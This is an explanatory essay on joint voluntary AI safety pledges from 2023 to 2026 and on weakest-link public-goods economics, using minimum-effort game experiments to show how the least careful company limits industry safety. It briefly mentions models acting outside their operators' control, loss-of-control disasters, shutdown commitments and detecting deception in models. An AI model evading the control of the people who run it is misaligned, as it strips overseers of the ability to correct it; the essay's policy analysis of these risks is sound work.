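# Weakest-link compliance in joint industry pledges on frontier AI safety

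## What have AI companies promised together, and what holds them to it?

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have signed a series of joint safety pledges, which are public promises that no law obliges them to keep. The pledges cover such things as testing a model for dangerous abilities, guarding it against theft and letting outsiders examine it. None of the main pledges includes a stated penalty, so each signatory decides for itself how much of the promise to keep. The problem of weakest-link compliance is that if one careless company can cause the harm that all of them promised to prevent, the safety of the whole group depends on the signatory that does least.

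The pledges concern frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models handle many unrelated tasks, from writing software to summarising a contract. A model that counted as frontier AI in 2023 no longer does, and a company can enter or leave the category depending on how capable its newest model is. The risks that recur in the pledges are help with biological or chemical weapons, attacks on computer networks, and models acting outside the control of the people who run them.

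A company makes a voluntary commitment when it publicly promises to behave in a way that no statute requires. The pledge itself imposes no fine for a breach, but breaking it can still harm the company, because customers, employees, journalists and legislators can compare its conduct with the text it signed.

Several pledges depend on safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. For example, a framework might set a threshold for a model's ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen, and commit the company to stronger safeguards once tests show that a model has crossed it. Each company writes its own framework and picks its own thresholds, so two companies with frameworks can hold themselves to very different standards.

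Elementary economics explains why companies would make such promises jointly. Freedom from a large AI accident is a public good, like clean air, because nobody can be shut out of it and one person can enjoy it without leaving less for others. Even a company that spent nothing on preventing an accident benefits, so each is tempted to free ride, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to provide it. Safety testing takes staff, computing power and weeks of delay, and a competitor that skips it saves all three. In a joint pledge, each company accepts these burdens on the understanding that its rivals will do the same. It can rely on that understanding only as far as it can find out whether they do, so the dates, checks and penalties in a pledge matter as much as the duties.

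### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them in September. In July 2024 the White House announced that Apple had also signed, bringing the total to 16, and called the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation".

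The companies took on eight practices. A pledge signed in Seoul the next year repeats the list in one paragraph, and AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, keeps a copy as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Companies are to have testers inside and outside the firm attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming). They are to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model. They are also to encourage outsiders to report flaws, help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, and report publicly what their models can and cannot do. The remaining three commitments are softer. Companies are to "work toward information sharing", "prioritize" research on risks to society, and use frontier AI on the world's great problems. None of the eight specifies a quantity,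 so a company that commissioned one outside test would keep the promise of outside testing just as a company that commissioned fifty would.

Within days of the July announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, bringing the membership to six. Members have signed no single list of duties, but membership works as a kind of promise. Under the founding announcement, a member must develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to their safety, and be willing to contribute to the Forum's joint work. The announcement gave no way to measure "strong commitment". The Forum supports safety research and publishes technical reports on good practice. In March 2025 its members also agreed to share information with one another about flaws in their models, threats from people trying to misuse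 them, and worrying new capabilities. This sharing is largely out of public view, so an outsider can hardly tell whether a member takes more information than it gives.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, were the first detailed joint pledge. Of the sixteen organisations that initially agreed to them, nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France and Zhipu.ai of China. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

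The main duty was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The framework had to cover how the company assesses a model's risks over its whole life, including before release. It had to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how the company chose them. It also had to describe the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds and the procedure the company will follow if those safeguards fail. The last requirement is the firmest commitment in any of the pledges, that the company will not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold.

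The qualifications weaken these commitments considerably. Each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether its models have crossed them. The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in AGORA's copy, qualifying risk assessment during training, the use of outside evaluations, government advice on thresholds, and the sharing of confidential details with governments. Signatories may withhold information from the public if it is commercially sensitive enough, and may change their approach later if they publish their reasons. They promise to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and others take part in assessing their models, so a signatory that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so. The written minimum, meaning the least that the text requires of every signatory, is a public document in the required form, and each signatory decides how much safety its document delivers.

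### Three pledges in the autumn of 2026

Three more joint texts appeared between late September and early December 2026. The one with the most specific duties came from a White House lunch on 29 September. The Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists its signatories as President Trump, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. The text is called both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for artificial intelligence in general.

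Each company undertakes to put in place what the accord calls four layers of controls and audits. A wire report on an Indian news site, Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), gives them almost in full:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and in use, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats and to models that break into systems on their own.
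2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board of directors that oversees the work and receives the reports of the teams and the auditors.

These layers follow the usual pattern of financial control in a large company, and the third goes further than anything in the Seoul text because it requires an outside examination. But the company picks the auditor, and the four layers provide for only a committee of the company's own board to read the auditor's report. They neither require publication nor set a standard that every company's controls must meet.

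Trump's description of the accord went beyond these duties. He told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that the companies would "be policing each other", while House Speaker Mike Johnson simply called the commitments voluntary (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). No layer gives one company the right to inspect another. The companies jointly agreed to meet regularly and update safety standards, and acknowledged that it may "make sense to codify" the steps in law one day. Trump also argued that the companies would behave because their own survival was at stake if something went wrong. That argument holds when an accident harms the company that caused it, but it is much weaker when the harm falls on strangers or the industry as a whole, because each company then has more reason to free ride.

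Rugaber and colleagues reported that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before. They also reported that experts disagreed about the accord. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with room for innovation. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing.

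The accord at first had no deadlines. In October the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work and told the companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, The Next Web). On 3 December the White House published deadlines that the task force, under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, had agreed with the six companies (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire its external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it will "aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board committee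 to review compliance.

The auditor must have a contract by New Year's Eve, but there is no deadline for starting or finishing the audit. The standards due in January are internal, so there may be six different sets. The board meeting is an aim rather than a requirement. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, a news report for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls the deadlines binding but says nobody knows what repercussions, if any, would follow a missed one. Stan describes the pledges as still voluntary, which fits the known facts better.

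On 9 November 2026, between the accord and its deadlines, President Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which both governments and companies signed. Counts of the signatories differ because the list changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), four civil society groups and ten companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Sakana AI. It describes the statement as open to new endorsements. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated 10 November, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for nine states, and omits Sakana AI, for nine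 companies. Neither page gives a reason. The Dutch version and the host's own, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include "verification" among the urgent matters, but the Canadian version does not contain the word.

In the general part of the Paris text, all signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", under the oversight of national authorities and with independent evaluation by third parties. These standards are the ones that the competent national authorities have set or recognised, so the promise has little content in a country whose authorities have set or recognised none.

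The passage addressed to developers of frontier models is looser. They commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to keep a means of shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. They also commit to support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The last qualification may matter most, because a company whose existing practice is to let no evaluator in could argue that it already complies.

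The commitments later in the text are worded more weakly. On internal oversight, developers "recognize the importance" of constant monitoring and of reporting lines that protect their own researchers, although they do commit to work on a clear governance structure. The signatories also recognise the value of better arrangements for sharing warnings about serious incidents, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The firmest joint commitment is to publish the non-sensitive findings of model evaluations in a standard format, so that readers can compare them. If companies did this, it would be much easier to spot the laggard, the signatory whose conduct falls furthest short of the pledge. But the text has no date for the first publication and no rule on who decides what is sensitive.

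The Dumfries House Principles are the latest and lightest of the six. King Charles III brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. Confidential talks followed, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British body that convenes international discussions, published ten principles on 4 December. They include prudence at the frontier, human accountability where the stakes are highest, and AI that is "safe, honest, and transparent by design". Each principle comes with practical implications. One of these, according to Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), is that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI takes part in the most serious decisions about health, justice, education or security.

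It is unclear whether companies signed the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse repeats the BBC's description of Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) describes the guidelines as "developed with" companies. The official announcement, the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), says participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and others contributed, and it disclaims any aim "to prescribe a regulatory system". Thesis9 points out that nobody checks whether companies live up to the principles, but that campaigners, journalists and regulators can quote them back at a company that departs from them.

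### The six pledges side by side

| Pledge | Signatories | Main duty | Deadline | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 companies; 15 by September 2023; Apple in July 2024 | Red-team models, protect model weights, report capabilities and limits | None | Nobody | None |
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | 4 founders (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI); Amazon and Meta from May 2024 | Show a "strong commitment" to safety; join in shared work | None | No outside body | None announced |
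| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 organisations; more by February 2025 | Publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk | February 2025 summit in France | The company, which explains "how, if at all" outsiders take part | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI (SpaceX) | Four layers of controls and audits | 31 December 2026 for team, auditor and roadmap; 31 January 2027 for internal standards and, as an aim, a board review | An auditor that the company hires; a committee of its board | None announced |
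| Paris Call, November 2026 | 10 companies on the Canadian list of 9 November; 9 on the Dutch list of 10 November | Disclose capabilities and known risks; keep a means of shutdown | None | Independent evaluators, "where appropriate" | None |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | No official list of signatories; at least six companies contributed | Ten broad principles | None | Nobody | None |

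Every pledge in the table sets duties, but only two set dates, only one requires an outside check with no escape clause, and none states a penalty. In the two pledges with dates, the deadlines apply to arrangements (a published document, a team, a contract with an auditor, a set of internal standards), not to results such as a model passing a given test. A lagging signatory could therefore meet every deadline and still run far greater risks than the others.

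The companies involved also differ from row to row. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had a part in all six. Google is absent from the Paris lists and Microsoft from the accord, so the frontier companies do not share a single written minimum.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris Call lacks teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Stanciuc also notes that the signatories agreed no shared limits on risk. The text supports the criticism, since it sets no deadlines for companies and no level of risk that they must not exceed.

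Zuckerberg, who drafted the White House accord, defended it to reporters as "a start" that the whole industry could agree on, and said it was never going to be the only thing the companies would do (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Events have partly borne him out, since the accord had neither a timeline nor penalties in September but had a timeline by December. However, a text that the whole industry can accept must be acceptable to its least willing member, which keeps the written minimum low. The 2023 commitments were also a start, and three years later the newest pledges still lack penalties. Outsiders may also find it hard to tell whether the six companies have met the accord's dates, because the roadmap is the only one of the five steps due by the end of January 2027 that a company has undertaken to announce.

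## When is an industry only as safe as its least careful company?

The damage a careless signatory can do depends on how the companies' efforts combine. If the group's safety is the sum of those efforts, a company that does nothing withholds only its own share. But if safety depends on the lowest effort alone, the same company can cancel the work of all the others.

### Sums, weakest links and best shots

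Economists used to treat the amount of a public good as the sum of what everybody contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added two other rules. Write x₁, x₂, …, xₙ for the contributions of n members and X for the amount of the good that all of them enjoy. Then:

- For a sum good, X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. A relief fund works this way, since every donation enlarges it by its own amount.
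- For a weakest-link good, X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), the smallest contribution.
- For a best-shot good, X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), the largest contribution. If several laboratories develop a vaccine, people will want the best one, and the others add little.

*Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (Riedl, Rohde and Strobel, 2011) retells Hirshleifer's illustration of a weakest-link good. On Anarchia, a flat island with no government, each citizen owns a wedge of land and builds a dyke along its stretch of coast. If the sea comes over one dyke, it floods the whole island, so the lowest dyke determines how well everyone is protected.

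Hirshleifer concluded that weakest-link goods suffer least from free riding. A citizen of Anarchia who saves money on a dyke floods their own house along with everyone else's, so they have a strong reason not to skimp. With a best-shot good, everyone can wait for somebody else to make the effort. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the predicted pattern in a laboratory experiment where players moved one after another.

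Many real cases lie between the sum and the weakest link. In a correction to the article, Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, gave a formula for them. Rank the contributions from smallest to largest and give each a weight:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A weighted sum of the companies' contributions is the ordinary sum if every weight is 1, and the weakest link if the smallest contribution has weight 1 and the rest have weight 0. Between these cases, the weights fall from the smallest contribution to the largest, so every contribution counts but the smallest counts most. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three companies, an extra unit of care at the least careful company does six times as much good as one at the most careful.

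### Why careful companies may still hold back

Game theorists study weakest-link goods with the minimum-effort game. All players choose a level of effort at the same time, and each receives:

payoff = a × (lowest effort in the group) − b × (own effort) + c

Here a is how much a player's payoff rises with each unit of the group's lowest effort, b is how much it falls with each unit of the player's own effort, and c is a fixed sum that keeps payoffs from going negative. The game assumes a > b > 0, so effort subtracts from a player's payoff but adds more than it subtracts if everyone matches it. For an AI company, effort would include the practices that *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) lists: testing systems for safety and security, evaluating their social impact before release, and being willing to delay a release or abandon a project.

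An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by moving alone. Suppose everyone else chooses level 5. A player who goes up to 6 loses b and gains nothing, because the lowest effort is still 5. A player who goes down to 4 saves b but loses a, which is larger. The same reasoning holds at every other level, so every common level of effort is an equilibrium, including the worst, even though every player would gain a − b each time they all moved up one level together.

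In the minimum-effort game, a player who is sure that the others will be careful does best by being careful too. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, where a player does better by cheating whatever the other side does. Players in the minimum-effort game may still be careless if they are unsure of one another.

In an example with six companies, the number that signed the White House accord, there are seven levels of effort and a = 20, b = 10 and c = 60. If all six choose level 7, each receives 20 × 7 − 10 × 7 + 60 = 130. If one drops to level 1, it receives 70, and each of the five careful companies receives 20 × 1 − 10 × 7 + 60 = 10. The lapse lowers the careless company's payoff by 60 and each careful company's by 120. If the five had known about the lapse in advance, they would have chosen level 1 as well and received 70.

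If each company independently keeps its word with probability 0.9, the chance that all six do so is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. For the sixteen original signatories of the Seoul commitments, it would be 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%. To have a 90% chance that six companies all comply, each would have to be about 98% reliable.

A company's decision to be careful depends on what it expects from the other five. If each of them chooses level 7 with probability p and level 1 otherwise, level 7 is the better bet only when p⁵ is greater than b/a, the ratio of safety's cost to its benefit. So p must exceed 87% if safety costs half its benefit, and about 96% if it costs 80%. A company that thinks each rival is 85% likely to choose level 7 would therefore hold back in both cases, although it would be careful if it trusted them more. Its rivals can make the same calculation about it, so they may hold back only because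 they expect it to.

A boom or a price war could tempt several companies to cut corners at once, so their lapses are not independent. If six companies are each 90% reliable, the chance that all comply is 53% when lapses are independent and higher when they tend to coincide. It can be anywhere from 40%, if no two companies ever lapse together, to 90%, if they all lapse together.

These calculations also assume that every company values safety at more than its cost. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, lets members differ and finds that the member with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the reliability of a weakest-link system. Adding identical members does not change the level of care members choose in the best equilibrium, but when costs differ, a larger group is less reliable on average because it is more likely to include a member for whom care is very expensive.

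A signatory may lag on safety for either of two reasons. It may want to be careful but doubt that its rivals will be, in which case evidence about their conduct would help. Or the benefit to itself may be smaller than the cost, in which case it will cut corners even if it trusts everyone. Trump's argument that AI companies would behave because their own survival was at stake amounts to a claim that the benefit to each company exceeds the cost. By contrast, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes restricting dangerous capabilities and securing model weights as collective-action problems in which a developer bears the competitive cost while the benefits go to society at large. Evidence about rivals will not be enough to change such a company's behavior, so the others need some way to make lagging less rewarding.

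### What happens in the laboratory

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) ran the first experiment with the minimum-effort game and reported it in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Crawford (1991) describes it in detail in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*. Groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates at Texas A&M University chose effort levels from 1 to 7 without talking to one another, and after each round they learned the lowest choice in the group. The payoffs were the same as in the six-company example, but in cents, so each player earned $1.30 in a round if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1.

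The players' first choices were widely spread, but within ten rounds 72% had moved to level 1. The lowest choice in the group fell much sooner, and was 1 in all seven sessions after the third round. The experimenters then removed the cost of effort by setting b to zero. 84% of the players chose level 7 immediately and 96% did so by the fifth round, which shows that they understood the game. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84% dropped to level 1 within five rounds, even though the group had just seen nearly everyone choose level 7.

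Pairs behaved differently under the same payoffs. When partners stayed together, 90% of players reached level 7 within seven rounds. When the experimenters reshuffled the pairs after every round, effort drifted with no clear trend. So a small group was not enough by itself, and players also needed to keep the same partner.

Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* collects results from several experiments with seven effort levels. The table gives the lowest effort in each group in the fifth round.

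| Players in the group | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Most of the damage occurs as groups grow from two players to six. That is discouraging for an accord among six companies, though ten groups of students are thin evidence, and the students faced harder conditions in some ways than companies do. They were strangers who could not talk, could not see who had chosen what, and had no law or reputation to worry about. AI companies can negotiate, publish their tests and hire one another's staff. Companies are worse off in one respect, because they may not learn of a rival's lapse until something goes wrong, while the students could see their group's lowest effort after every round.

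### Four ways out of the low outcome

Letting players communicate before they choose is the remedy closest to a joint pledge. In *The effects of costless pre-play communication* (Blume and Ortmann, 2007), groups of nine played eight rounds. Before each round, every player sent a number from 1 to 7 indicating their planned choice, and a screen showed how many had sent each number. The messages were free and non-binding, but they helped groups coordinate on the highest effort. Riedl and colleagues reviewed other experiments and report that communication works in very small groups but has mixed results in somewhat larger ones.

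Talk may help less among companies. Blume and Ortmann discuss the game theorist Robert Aumann's objection that a promise carries no information if the speaker would want others to believe it even when it is false. A company that intends to cut corners still gains, or at least loses nothing, if its rivals believe its pledge and stay careful. It would sign whether or not it meant to comply, so its signature reveals little about its plans.

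Bonuses are another way to raise the lowest effort in a group. In *A Change Would Do You Good*, Brandts and Cooper (2004) set up imaginary firms of four employees who each chose to work hard for 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours a week. Each employee received a bonus tied to the lowest number of hours anyone in the firm chose. For the first ten rounds, the bonus was so small that moving from 0 to 10 hours paid off only if the chance of all three colleagues doing the same was above five in six, or about 94% for each colleague. By the tenth round, at least one employee was choosing zero hours in 45 of the 58 firms.

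The experimenters then raised the bonus in 48 of the firms, and 33 of these had a higher minimum after ten more rounds. The largest bonus, which reduced the trust required in each colleague to just over three in four, did no better than the smaller ones. Brandts and Cooper conclude that the increase worked mainly as a signal for everyone to move together. The gains were fairly durable. When the experimenters later withdrew part or all of the increase from 19 firms, ten had the same minimum nine rounds later, although two of those had already been stuck at zero.

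Of the 38 firms that had been at zero before their bonus rose, 11 were still there ten rounds later, and only 15 had all four employees at 40 hours. Employees in this experiment could see all four choices, without names. Brandts and Cooper report that recoveries were substantially less common in related work where players saw only the lowest choice. People who raised their effort apparently needed others to notice it. This is an argument for publishing comparable test results from every AI company that signs a pledge, so that others can see a careful company's effort even while the least careful one limits the group's safety.

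Weber tried starting with small groups and growing them slowly. Two players began alone and in most sessions reached level 7. Others then joined, almost always one at a time, until the group had 12 members. In nine sessions the newcomers had seen all the earlier results. Five of these groups kept a minimum of at least 3 for two or more rounds at full size, and three of the five held level 7, which none of the groups that began with 12 players managed. In three other sessions the newcomers knew nothing about the group's past, and every group fell to level 1 by the time it had eight members. A shared record of success protected the larger groups because old and new members knew from it what to expect of one another.

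*Maintaining efficiency while integrating entrants from lower-performing groups* tested rules for admitting players from a low-performing group into a successful one. Admitting one entrant per round and requiring an entry exam both helped the successful group stay successful. Among the joint pledges, the Frontier Model Forum comes closest to this approach because it sets conditions for entry, while the Seoul commitments took in all their original signatories at once.

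The most effective remedy in these experiments was exclusion. Riedl and colleagues let players in groups of 8 and 24 choose whom to interact with for 30 rounds. Two players interacted only if both agreed, and the lowest effort among a player's partners determined that player's benefit. Having fewer partners reduced the payoff in proportion, so shutting somebody out lowered both players' payoffs. Effort drifted down as usual in groups without this choice, but with it even groups of 24 quickly reached the point where everybody chose level 7 and interacted with everybody else. In the early rounds, careful players shut out careless ones, who then raised their effort to get back in. Payoffs were 40 to 60% higher than without the choice. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, also found that large groups mostly reached high effort when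 players could leave a group and groups could merge.

Excluding careless participants gives the others much less protection against the worst AI hazards than it did in the laboratory. There, a player who broke off contact with a careless partner was safe from that partner's low effort. AI companies that expel a careless rival from an industry body are still exposed to whatever that rival's model does. A company that values the benefits the body controls, such as shared information on threats, joint research and a good reputation, may improve to keep them. If it does not, expelling it leaves the others as vulnerable as before.

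Companies can get assurance more easily by acting in sequence. Varian shows that when members of a weakest-link group act one after another and can see earlier members' efforts, the only equilibrium is the best one available. The first mover knows that the next will match a high effort, as long as both value safety enough. If a company adopts a strict safeguard early and lets others verify it, the rest have one less source of doubt. The level of safety they reach will still be no higher than the least motivated member wants.

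### When a few companies can tip the rest

In a minimum-effort game with six companies, five have to become more careful before the sixth gains by doing the same. As long as two companies are careless, neither gains by improving alone, because the other keeps the minimum low. A coalition therefore needs every company but one, which is a very demanding condition. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) describes a related situation in which a smaller coalition may be enough.

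The leading example is airline security. An airline can pay to screen its own bags, but a bomb may still arrive in a bag transferred from an airline that did not screen it. In many cases there are two equilibria, one where every airline invests in protection and one where none does. As the number of unprotected airlines grows, the incentive to invest can shrink towards zero, because an airline that is likely to be hit through another airline gains little from screening its own bags.

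A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose that a disaster would cost each of six companies $1,000 million and can happen to a company only once. An unprotected company has a 20% chance of causing its own disaster, and each unprotected rival independently has a 10% chance of passing one on to it. Protection costs $150 million and removes only the 20% risk. If k rivals are unprotected, protection is worth 0.2 × 0.9ᵏ × $1,000 million:

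- With no unprotected rivals, it is worth $200 million.
- With two, it is worth $162 million.
- With three, it is worth about $146 million.
- With five, it is worth about $118 million.

When nobody else is protected, the $150 million is a bad investment, so all six companies may stay unprotected indefinitely. If two commit anyway, each of the other four still has three unprotected rivals and stays out. Three companies are enough to tip the industry, because each of the remaining three then has only two unprotected rivals, which makes protection worth more than it costs, and they all join.

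Heal and Kunreuther's *Interdependent Security* presents a general version of the model. It calls the smallest group that can tip the others into investing the minimum critical coalition, and shows that this group is also the cheapest. Their *You Only Die Once* (2003) extends the analysis to members who differ from one another, and finds conditions under which one member's change sets off a cascade. Their *Supermodularity and Tipping* (2006) shows that tipping can occur where there are "increasing differences", meaning that each member gains more from investing the more the others invest. Where other people's care makes one's own less necessary, as with vaccination when most neighbours are already immune, a coalition of careful members makes free riding easier.

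The model fits AI companies to the extent that one company's accident damages the others' business. A disaster at a single laboratory might lead governments to halt all frontier training, and careful companies would then lose revenue too. If three or four leading companies adopted real safeguards, they would reduce that danger and make safeguards a better investment for everyone else. But this tipping effect depends on what each company expects to lose. A company that expects people outside the industry to bear the harm, or that would have to give up most of its revenue to comply, may not adopt safeguards even when all its rivals have.

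### Which AI hazards have a weakest link?

Theft of model weights is close to a pure weakest-link problem. If several companies hold comparable models, a thief needs to break into only one and will look for the least protected. Security at the other companies then protects their own trade secrets but does little for the public. Riedl and colleagues note that intruders usually enter a computer network through a weakly protected point and use it to reach other parts of the network. The same problem therefore exists within each company, where one careless contractor can undo an expensive security system.

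A company has a commercial reason to guard its weights, but a thief may have a stronger reason to steal them. In Varian's model of attack and defence, the side with more at stake relative to its costs has the advantage. A defender with the advantage does just enough to make the attacker give up, but if the attacker has it, the defender has to spend all it can and the attacker keeps trying. A foreign intelligence service could value a model's weights far above the sales the company could lose, so the security that suits the company may be much too low for everyone else.

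Someone who wants help with a biological attack needs only one model that is capable enough and has safeguards weak enough to get around. Five companies with excellent safeguards can delay that person, but they cannot prevent the harm if a sixth has poor ones. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) argues that even if OpenAI dealt with every risk from its own systems, others might still deploy dangerous capabilities. That possibility can also tempt a careful company to relax its own rules.

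Attacks on computer networks are a more mixed case. One permissive model could be enough to enable a very damaging attack, so the risk of such an attack depends on the least careful company. But much of the harm from cybercrime is the sum of many smaller attacks. A company that blocks criminals from using its model stops some of them, especially those without the skill or patience to switch to another model. Hirshleifer's descending weights therefore describe cyberattacks better than the pure minimum does.

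Every company running a capable enough model adds its own chance of a loss-of-control disaster. If five companies each have a 1% chance of causing one in a given year and a sixth has a 10% chance, all independent, the chance of at least one disaster that year is about 14%. If the sixth company improves to 1%, the total falls to about 6%. If the other five instead cut their risk tenfold, to 0.1% each, it falls only to about 10%. Reforming the one careless company therefore reduces the total risk more than a large improvement by all the others, though their improvement still helps.

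When safety is a pure weakest-link good, extra spending by the safest company achieves nothing until the least careful company improves. With the in-between kind, which *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) calls "weaker-link" goods, extra spending always achieves a little. The paper shows that weaker-link goods have a single equilibrium, whereas pure weakest-link goods have many possible outcomes, and companies can get stuck waiting for one another. Free riding can still keep safety low at the single equilibrium.

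A lagging company does little damage to shared safety research, though it may use other companies' work without contributing any. Once a company publishes a good method for detecting deception in a model, everyone can use it, and a rival that publishes nothing does not make the method worse. A single breakthrough is a best-shot good, while the steady accumulation of smaller findings is closer to a sum. The danger, which Hirshleifer saw in best-shot goods, is that too few companies will pay for research that all of them can copy.

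Each company still has to apply safety research to its own models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and calls for stronger incentives and accountability to close the gap between the best methods and common practice. A discovery by the best laboratory raises the level of safety every company could reach, but the lowest level in practice stays the same until the least careful company adopts the discovery.

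Defensive tools, such as software that finds and repairs security flaws or systems that detect a new disease early, also depend mainly on the best producer. One excellent tool may protect millions of people whether or not other AI companies build their own. It can even reduce the damage from a careless company's model, so such tools partly substitute for raising the worst performer's conduct. But their protection is limited by whether people use them. A hospital that does not install a software repair stays exposed, and an attacker may look for such a hospital.

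### Does a careless company with weak models matter?

One objection to the weakest-link argument is that it gives too much importance to minor companies. A start-up whose model cannot help anyone build a weapon does not endanger the world, even if it has no safety staff. If the argument counted every company that trains a model, the lowest safety standard would always be close to zero, and the leading companies' efforts would look pointless.

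Today's weak models don't lower the industry's safety against harms they can't cause. For each hazard, the safety floor is the lowest level of safeguards among the companies whose models can cause that harm. Suppose that six companies have safeguards at levels 7, 6, 6, 5, 3 and 1, and the company at level 1 has a model too weak to help with a biological attack. The floor for that hazard is 3, so a campaign to raise it should focus on the company at level 3 rather than the one at level 1.

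But the set of capable companies changes. If the careless company's next model is strong enough to help with such an attack, the floor falls from 3 to 1 when the model is released, even though no company has lowered its standards. A company can also gain the capability by stealing another company's weights. A sensible pledge would therefore require safeguards before a model reaches the dangerous level, and its members would watch companies approaching that level as well as those already there.

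The capability threshold also differs by hazard. A model that is useless for designing a pathogen may be good enough to write fraudulent emails or find simple software flaws. The same company can therefore limit the industry's safety against one hazard but not another, so a single ranking of companies by general ability will not show whose carelessness matters for each hazard.

The least careful capable company could be a signatory or a company outside the pledge. If it is outside, then even if every signatory complied fully, the public would be only as well protected against weakest-link hazards as that company's precautions allowed.

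## How does one company's lapse lower the standards of the others?

A careless company does more damage if its rivals respond by becoming less careful. They may shorten their tests to keep up with it, or copy a shortcut that seems to have worked. Under some companies' safety frameworks, a rival's lapse can also justify weakening their own safeguards.

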